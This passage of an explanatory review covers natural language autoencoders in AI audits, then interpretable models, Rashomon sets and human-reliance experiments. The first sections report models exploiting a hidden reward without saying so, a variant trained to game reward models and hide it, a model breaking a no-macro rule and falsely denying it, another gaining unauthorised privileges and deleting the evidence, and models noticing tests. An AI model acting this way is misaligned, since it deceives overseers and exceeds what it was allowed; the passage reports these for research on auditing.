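When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the altered lines were incoherent.

Adding a direction that contains "mouse" might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the original activation held a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, Opus gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not name any number. The setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce Opus's original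 behaviour with the public version of the model.

Another investigation examined why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In a message that mentioned vodka, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the responses in the original language, and they later found training data that fitted this description. This is the most convincing check in the case studies because the data exists independently of the NLA and the search could have found nothing.

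The researchers also tested the method on a model whose hidden behavior they already knew, a variant of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal that it was doing so. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The variant's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws, among them a preference for recipes with chocolate. AI agents audited the variant to find the common cause of its odd habits. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the variant's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

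This is an improvement, but the test was easier than auditing an unfamiliar model because the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the reward models behind them, and an auditor without that earlier work would not know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the variant, so it had indirectly learned about the invented study, and some of its references to reward-model bias could have come from its own parameters instead of the activation it was describing.

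### Evidence that models register a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and developers want to know whether they also suspect one without saying so. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion, but an NLA description included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

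To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each token. They counted a response as aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus showed awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

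As expected, the measure also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards those produced by a prompt about being tested, and fell when they pushed them the other way. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven tests, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results are good evidence that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested, because it might detect only that a prompt looks artificial or resembles a familiar benchmark. For SWE-bench, the grader counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but the phrase fits either reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages are not estimates of how strongly the model suspects anything. The percentages also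 depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a philosophical objection to NLAs. It argues that good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that the description is right about what the activation does in the model.

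In their example, an NLA describes a state as one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reference to apologetic words identifies the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor. The phrase about softening bad news is a claim about the state's role. If the phrase adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it would not change the score. If it does affect the reconstruction, a false claim that changed the estimate in the same way would get the same score. For example, a description of the model as estimating the reader's social class could in principle score just as well. An intervention could distinguish the two descriptions, as in the experiment that swapped Texas for California, because they predict different behaviour when someone suppresses the state.

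In both the edited rhyme and the edited reward, a change of wording altered the model's output. A defender could cite these edits, which Šekrst and Geld take to show that the words pick out states that influence the output. But the reward experiment doesn't establish whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

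Experiments support the claim that a description can identify an activation without being accurate. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one publicly released NLA, using its reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor converted different descriptions into activations, and the test compared how close each result was to the real activation. The verbaliser's own description produced a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in the description, such as "trademark" to "copyright", while leaving almost all of the wording intact. The original produced a closer match than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time in a sample of 35. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from chance.

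The test may understate the reconstructor's ability because it assumes that the original description is true. NLAs often invent details, and if a claim was already false before it was altered, there is no reason to expect the original version to win. If half of the altered claims were false to begin with, and the original won 50% of those comparisons, it would have won about 70% of the rest. But Denamganaï tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it, so it remains unknown how well the reconstructor handles claims about the model's own processing.

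Other researchers found that an NLA's descriptions can be mostly false and still allow good reconstruction. They warm-started an NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained normally. A grading model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normal NLA. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of the information it needed. Both NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the result may not hold for larger models.

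### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede most of the facts behind the objection. Given a text about Korean historical records, their NLA named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. False claims were common, though usually related to the subject, and their frequency changed little during training. Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it could also infer things that the activation does not contain.

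The researchers therefore advise users to read descriptions for their themes and to give a specific claim more weight if it recurs at several nearby tokens. Both rules have some support, since thematic and recurring claims were more often true when the researchers checked them against the text. Deleting a true claim also usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. A partly false description, like an idealised scientific model, can be useful to someone who knows which parts to ignore. However, all of this evidence concerns claims about the text, and nobody has comparable error rates for claims about the model's reasoning.

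Several teams have tried to reduce the made-up details in these descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) find that ordinary training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. They reduced these details by training for descriptions that distinguish whole distributions of possible activations instead of rebuilding a single one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when they applied the reward throughout training.

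These methods check descriptions against the text, so they do not directly reward a correct account of what a state does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explicitly sets a similar limit, evaluating whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, but not whether the description captures the model's later computation.

### Confirming a concealed aim

The developers' main safeguard is to treat an NLA's output as a hypothesis and confirm it by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is sound in the cases that need it least. Researchers can confirm that a model planned a rhyme by steering it, but when they suspect a model of strategic deception, they have no record of its true aims to check against. The researchers in the Haiku audit knew the answer only because someone had planted it.

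This is too pessimistic about the evidence available. The researchers who investigated the Russian replies did not know the true cause in advance either, and they found confirmation in the training data. A claim about a concealed aim can also be tested against its predictions. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose editing the clause about the state's purpose, running both versions through the reconstructor, and checking whether the difference changes the target's behaviour as the clause predicts. If the edit does not affect the reconstruction, the score does not support the clause. A successful edit would leave several readings open, as in the reward experiment, but researchers could narrow them down by testing the target in situations where the readings predict different behaviour.

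The NLA descriptions in Anthropic's 2026 audits vary in how far other evidence can confirm them. In one task from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The NLA's descriptions treated this line as a way to mislead a grader. The program shows that the declaration was false, so the NLA was needed only for the motive. In another case that Bazzani and Mossing recount, an early version of Mythos Preview gained privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The descriptions treated the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, which the model's actions make plausible. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. Those transcripts contain nothing to compare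 with the description, so Šekrst and Geld's objection is strongest in this case.

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble parts of such audits and have known answers. In one set, they asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or when a book was written. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions revealed information that the model's activations contained but the model could not report when asked.

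Another test comes closer to measuring what a state does. Researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and ran it again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A grading model then had to work this out from an NLA description alone. Its performance improved early in NLA training, but neither further training nor a better NLA design raised it much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

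This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a concealed aim, because they often need to know how the model would act if it expected nobody to check. It also means better reconstruction may not help. In some of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, scores fell during later training even as reconstruction kept improving.

Finding nothing suspicious in an NLA's descriptions provides even less assurance. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measure detected that suspicion. The 50 sampled tokens had mostly missed the relevant passage, but the descriptions of tokens right beside it did not mention a test either. Each description can run to about 500 tokens, so auditors have to choose which tokens of a long transcript to examine.

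## Using a readable model from the start

Transcoders and natural language autoencoders help researchers read networks that nobody designed to be readable. Rudin would instead use a readable model from the start for decisions such as bail, loans and medical treatment. She argues that simplified explanations of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. She also thinks, as an empirical matter, that complex models are no more accurate on most problems of this kind, so an institution that uses one accepts its opacity without gaining accuracy.

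Rudin's main example is the court risk score COMPAS. She reports that three if-then rules, which use only a defendant's age and number of past crimes, predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of these facts, the chance that a form contains at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The three rules leave it out too, but a judge can see that by reading them.

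Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, recommend readable models as the default where outcomes are hard to predict and readable models have done well on similar problems. They would accept a black box if it is always right, if its output needs no explanation (such as a program that outlines an organ in a scan), or if nobody has a practical way to build a readable model for the task. They also use black boxes as a benchmark, where the developer first finds out how accurate a complex model can be and then tries to match that accuracy with a readable one.

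### The Rashomon set

This advice works only if an accurate readable model exists. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film by Akira Kurosawa in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a class that come close to the best one:

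$$R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\theta$ is the margin. If the lowest error is 25% and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of at most 26%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

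Rudin and colleagues illustrate the effect with the loan data that FICO supplied for the 2018 competition on explaining black boxes. These are some of their results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

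Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The additive risk model is readable because it computes a small score for each category of facts, such as late payments, and combines the scores. Results varied by about two points between test sets, so the table does not show that the additive model is the best, but it gives no sign that complexity helped. A single tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%.

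In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) explain why a large Rashomon set tends to contain simple models. Suppose that 1% of the models in a complex class are good, and that the simple models are like a random sample of 500 from that class. The chance that none of the 500 is good is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If only 0.1% of the complex models are good, the chance rises to about 61%.

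Nobody chooses simple models at random, so the main theorem uses two other conditions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within some distance $\delta$ of it, and a small change to a model must change its error only slightly. Each ball of radius $\delta$ that fits in the set then contains at least one simple model. A larger set has room for more non-overlapping balls, so it contains more simple models.

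The conditions can fail. A decision tree cannot approximate the parity of ten bits if every path tests fewer than ten of them, so no small tree is a good model for that task. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real methods and data. They suggest a practical sign instead, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats as a rule of thumb. If very different algorithms reach similar accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a readable model in it. The FICO data show this sign. But it is only a correlation, and several algorithms could also score alike because they all miss the same pattern.

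### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Large Rashomon sets seem to be common in medicine, lending and criminal justice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise, randomness in the outcome that the recorded facts cannot predict. For example, two released prisoners with identical records may fare differently because only one finds a job.

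Suppose that chance flips each outcome with probability $\rho$. A model whose error was $L$ without noise then has the error

$$L_\rho = L + \rho\,(1 - 2L)$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, a complex model's error rises from 10% to 26% and a simple model's rises from 14% to 28.4%, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4. If the margin $\theta$ is 3 points, the noise brings the simple model into the Rashomon set, although it is still less accurate than the complex one.

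Noise can remove the rest of the gap by making complex models harder to fit. The argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. In the example, the variance of the complex model's error on a single case, $L(1-L)$, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models, which does better on new cases.
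4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so an even simpler good model probably exists.

Experiments support the last two steps. As Semenova and colleagues flipped more of the labels in four real datasets, shallower trees did best on held-out data. Across 19 datasets, simpler model classes had higher Rashomon ratios.

The proofs are narrower. For step 2, the proof gives an upper limit on the gap between training error and true error. This limit rises with noise, so a larger gap is possible but not proven to occur. For step 4, the result is proven for decision trees, assuming that every leaf of every good tree is right clearly more often than it is wrong and that some features are useless on their own. Semenova and colleagues state that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Rudin makes a stronger claim in an interview, *On Rashomon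 sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), describing results that hold "under very general conditions".

The limit in step 2 also shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training cases, so noise matters less when data are plentiful. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concedes that enormous neural networks dominate vision and language, and explains this by the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. This explanation fits language less well, because the next word of a text is often very hard to predict, yet large networks trained on vast amounts of text still predict it far better than small ones. Noise therefore favours simple models mainly when cases are scarce, as they usually are in a hospital but may not be on a global payment platform.

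Noise does not help surrogates in this way, because their labels are the complex model's outputs, which contain no random flips. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a real trade-off between simplicity and fidelity in surrogates. A developer might need a huge tree to imitate a network closely, even if a seven-leaf tree could replace it. A good replacement may be a poor surrogate because two models that are each 72% accurate can disagree on as many as 56% of cases.

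### How large a difference a test can detect

Noisy outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a complex model is better. A model that is right on 75% of 400 test cases has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

If a rival model scores 77% on a separate test of the same size, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points, so the two-point lead could easily be luck.

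A paired comparison, which runs both models on the same cases, is more precise because cases that are easy or hard for both models cancel out. Suppose only the complex model is right on 16 of the 400 cases, and only the simple model is right on 8. The lead is again two points, but its standard error is now about 1.2 points. This is still not conclusive, because 24 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. With the same rate of disagreement, the lead would reach twice its standard error at about 600 cases, whereas testing the models on separate sets of cases would require more than 3,500 cases for each model.

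An inconclusive test does not show that the models are equal. If the two-point lead is real, a lender that assesses 100,000 applicants a year would make about 2,000 more correct predictions with the complex model. Small tests can support the claim that nobody has demonstrated a benefit from complexity, but ruling out a benefit requires a large benchmark.

### Accuracy on tables of data

Much depends on which readable model a benchmark includes. Rudin argues that when Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity, he was probably thinking of weighted sums and of trees from a 1984 program that built them greedily. A weighted sum has to treat every extra year of age alike. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

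$$\text{score} = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{past crimes}) + \dots$$

A reader can look at each feature's curve by itself. The curve for age, for example, can fall steeply through a defendant's twenties and then level off. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, which would let the model represent the product of two numbers.

Modern additive models can predict almost as well as boosted trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares one of them, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), with LightGBM, a standard program for boosted trees. On 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.9080 for EBM and 0.9094 for LightGBM. But the EBM models had an average of 2,278 components, a count that grows with the detail of their curves. Rule-based and other compact models with roughly 94 to 140 components ranked lower over the full set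 of 40 datasets. An additive model's curves may still be easy to read one at a time, but a person would take longer to work out its score than a CURB65 score.

Weighted sums fall much further behind. *TabArena* (2025) is a maintained benchmark of 51 datasets. One of its measures, as defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026), is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. In 2025 this was 30.6% for weighted sums and between 7.6% and 9.1% for three kinds of boosted trees, all tuned and combined into ensembles. If the best method on a dataset has an AUC of 0.90, and error is one minus the AUC, a method 7.6% behind would have an AUC of about 0.892 and one 30.6% behind about 0.856.

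Boosted trees are no longer the strongest competition. A tabular foundation model is a network that has already trained on many other tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. *TabTune* (2025), a paper on a software library for such models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, reports that the best method's error was 16.1% below that of CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, up from 7.6% in 2025.

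The gap is wider on small datasets. For tuned CatBoost, *TabPFN-3.5* reports a gap of 18.4% on the 36 smallest datasets and 16.3% on all 51, which implies about 11% on the 15 largest. This counts against the argument from noise, which predicts that complexity helps least when cases are scarce. That prediction assumes that a model learns only from the dataset it is given, but a foundation model has also learned from other tables. If additive models are about level with boosted trees, they probably trail the newest foundation models by a few points too, though these benchmarks do not compare the two directly. Rudin's claim that black boxes have no advantage on such data is harder to defend now than it was in 2018.

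Readable models can also take more work to build. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep a model small took much longer to train. They call this an interpretability tax. Additive models and methods that search for a short formula usually performed best at predicting a number, but the ranking was harder to foresee when the task was to predict a category. Training times are falling as solvers improve. Vidal and Ferry cite speedups of a thousand to a million times since the early 2000s for one widely used kind of solver.

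### Faults that people found by reading the model

The asthma rule looks correct when a model is scored on a fixed dataset, because the rule holds in the test data as well. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records was slightly more accurate than random forests and boosted trees, with an AUC of about 0.86 against about 0.85. Its terms for asthma, chest pain and heart disease all lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete such a term or redraw its curve without changing the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because related features, such as another lung complaint, could pick up part of the effect.

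Rudin's own example is the New York power grid, where from 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records that went back to the 1880s. On the same version of the data, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The simple models were more useful because the team could show them to power engineers, who spotted errors in the data and mistaken assumptions about it. After the team corrected these, the predictions improved considerably.

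Rudin tells the story more strongly in the 2026 interview, saying that her first attempt with a black box was "a disaster" and that the simple models became far more accurate than the black boxes. Some of that improvement must have come from the corrected data, which a complex model could also have used. The case still supports her view that comparing models on fixed data misses the main benefit of a readable model, which is that experts can help correct the data. That benefit depends on the people reading the model noticing what is wrong, which they do not always do.

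### Concept bottlenecks for images

A readable model needs readable inputs. Age and blood pressure mean something to a doctor, but the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray does not, so a short rule about pixels would explain nothing.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues developed in a 2020 paper of that name, insert a readable layer between the image and the answer:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; \hat{c} = g(x) \;\rightarrow\; \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

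A neural network $g$ takes the image $x$ and computes scores $\hat{c}$ for concepts that people have chosen, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. A second predictor $f$ computes the answer $\hat{y}$ from those scores alone. A doctor who thinks the network has missed a bone spur can correct that score and see how the answer changes.

On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error in grading severity was about 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 species of bird, the error rate was about 20% with the bottleneck and 17.5% without it. Training the model's two parts separately raised the error rate on birds to about 24%.

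Training both parts together improves accuracy partly because the concept scores can carry extra information. A score of 0.7 instead of 0.8 for "bone spur" might encode something about the image unrelated to spurs, so the score no longer measures only what its label suggests. Later researchers found that this happens and called it leakage. The method also requires people to choose the concepts and label the training images with them. It makes the last step from findings to diagnosis readable, but $g$ is still a network that nobody can read, so a doctor has to check the findings against the image herself.

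### Weight-sparse transformers

There is no obvious short list of concepts for language, so OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest, which were most of them, to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

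They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, and replaced the removed parts with their average activity. The circuits that remained were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense transformers that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit still does the task when the rest of the network is disabled, and the network fails without the circuit. This is much stronger evidence of mechanistic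 faithfulness than a surrogate can offer, because the circuit is part of the model that produces the answer.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At that rate, if a dense model took one month to train, a readable counterpart would take between 8 and 83 years to train on the same hardware. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao told *MIT Technology Review* that the model was perhaps as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, though his team had not compared them directly.

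Rebuilding a leading model this way would be too expensive, so the researchers also trained "bridges" between a sparse model and an existing dense one. At each layer, one part of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. A researcher can then change a quantity she understands in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. In early tests, this moved the dense model's output in the expected direction. But the sparse model is then a surrogate again, so the researcher again has to establish that it uses the same steps as the dense model.

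### Whether a readable model reveals the world or only itself

When a readable model makes a decision, a person can read the model to learn how it did so. It is less clear what the model shows about borrowers or patients if many other models fit the data equally well. To measure how much several models of the FICO data relied on particular features, Rudin and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time among the applicants and recorded how much the error grew. A value of 1.18 means that the error grew by 18%, and 1.00 means that the model did not rely on the feature.

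| Model | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The last two models are both readable and about equally accurate. A refused applicant who read the logistic regression would conclude that she should pay down her credit cards, but under the additive model this would probably make little difference. Each explanation is true of its own model, and the one she receives depends on which model the lender happened to choose.

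Additive models can disagree even when they use the same features. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared programs for fitting these models and found that equally accurate models could contain contradictory patterns. Models that used very few features were easier to read, but they sometimes missed patterns and treated rare groups unfairly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) suggests choosing among such models to suit the individual user. This may help people read a model, but it is not evidence that the model's curves are correct.

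The noise that makes room for simple models also makes individual decisions more arbitrary. Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on how often the good models disagree with one another, averaged over all their distinct sets of predictions:

$$2(\hat{L} + \theta)\bigl(1 - (\hat{L} + \theta)\bigr) + 2\theta$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the lowest error in the class. With a margin of one point and a lowest error of 2%, good models can disagree on at most about 8% of people on average. With a lowest error of 25%, the limit is about 40%. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but in a noisy field a readable model's accuracy gives a refused applicant little assurance that another good model would have refused her too.

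A developer can examine the whole Rashomon set before choosing a model. The program TreeFARMS lists every small decision tree within a chosen margin of the best, and experts can then pick one that fits their knowledge or treats groups more equally. Rudin also uses the set to separate features that all good models use from those that only some use. Someone who saw only the logistic regression in the table might mistake a quirk of that model for a fact about the data, and comparing models protects against this error.

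Using a readable model does not prevent errors caused by misleading data. The asthma pattern was real in the hospital records, so it could appear in every good model, and the researchers needed medical knowledge to recognise its cause.

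## What people do with a readable model

An expert who read the pneumonia model spotted the asthma fault, but other readers may miss a visible fault. Researchers have tested this by showing some people how a model reaches its outputs and others only the outputs.

### Four outcomes

These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- *Simulation*: can people predict what the model will output for a new case?
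- *Following*: do they accept its output when it is right?
- *Rejecting*: do they overrule it when it is wrong?
- *Confidence*: do they feel that it is right?

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) uses "overreliance" for following incorrect advice and "underreliance" for ignoring correct advice.

People can get better at simulating a model without getting better at rejecting its wrong outputs, because rejecting an output also requires knowing something about the case. A doctor can add up a CURB-65 score perfectly and still overlook a condition that the score leaves out. People can also become more confident without judging any better, and may then accept more of the model's advice, both good and bad.

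Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them. Its users follow 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they get 56 + 12 = 68 cases right. Then the developer adds explanations, and users become 15 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. They now get 68 + 9 = 77 cases right, although they reject less of the wrong advice than before. In general, if agreement rises by $d$ for right and wrong advice alike, and the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, accuracy changes by

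$$d\,(2p - 1)$$

The same explanations would therefore make users less accurate on any group of patients for whom the AI is usually wrong. If a study reports only overall accuracy, readers cannot tell whether users judged better or deferred more to the AI. Campagner et al. (2026) list more specific measures, such as the share of correct advice that users agreed with and the ratio of correct to incorrect disagreements.

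### The price of an apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured the four outcomes separately. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that computed a weighted sum.

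The researchers randomly varied how they presented the model. Some participants saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the weights (a "clear" model) and others saw only the prediction (a "black box"). Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

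The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. In the test, they guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at simulating its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate on average than the participants who adjusted its predictions. The clear two-feature group reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices.

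The last apartment in the test was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who saw a clear model corrected this inflated figure less than people who saw a black box, even though their screens showed the weight that caused it. The repeat experiment gave the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with clear models also made larger errors than people with black boxes, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

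In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway. People moved about as far for the clear two-feature model as for the eight-feature black box. This time, people with clear models were no worse at correcting the model's large errors.

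Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the difference in the earlier experiments came partly from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants gave their final estimates while their own guess of the model's output was still on the screen. Those with a clear model had correctly guessed its high output and stayed near that number. Those with a black box had wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they had guessed lower, and their final estimates were closer to a sensible price.

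Anchoring on these guesses cannot be the whole explanation. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step, and people with a clear model still corrected its errors less. The difference was no longer detectable when the screen showed a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the researchers' other suggestion, that the visible weights had drawn attention away from the apartment itself.

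The experiments show that people can understand a model's arithmetic and still miss its mistakes. However, the participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they had little incentive to check carefully, and professional valuers might have done better.

### How large a model people can simulate

Participants who saw the weights of the clear eight-feature model predicted their model's output less accurately than any other group, including those who saw no weights. The model was readable in principle, since anyone could work out the sum with a pencil in a few minutes, but probably few participants did this for every apartment.

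Nobody has established a comparable limit for decision trees and rule lists. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists several factors that can make rules harder to follow, including the number of rules, conditions per rule and different features, and the overlap between rules. It notes that nobody has fully investigated their effects. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), lists of more than about ten rules can become "surprisingly daunting to interpret". It also describes experiments in which people took longer over more complex rules, and in which rule size and repeated terms affected speed, accuracy and confidence.

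Developers often allow much larger models. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) limits its explanations to 32 rules with up to five conditions each. It cites research on how people simplify decisions to justify this limit, but that research supports having some limit, not this particular one.

The format also affects how much a reader has to check. A tree five questions deep can have 32 leaves, but a reader who wants the output for one patient answers only five questions. The same tree written as separate rules has 160 conditions, and the reader may have to check many of them before finding the rule that applies. Someone looking for a fault has more to check in either format, because the fault could be in any of the 32 leaves.

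A smaller model may not seem more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes conflicting results. One study found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and their interpretability. In another, larger models did not reduce 100 students' sense of understanding and may have increased it. In a third, from 1993, medical experts rejected a program's rules because they were too short.

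Current evidence suggests that laypeople can simulate a sum of two features fairly well, but that eight weights are already too many for people working quickly. About ten rules is a reasonable working limit for rule lists, though this figure is based more on experience than on measurement.

### Clinicians and a biased model

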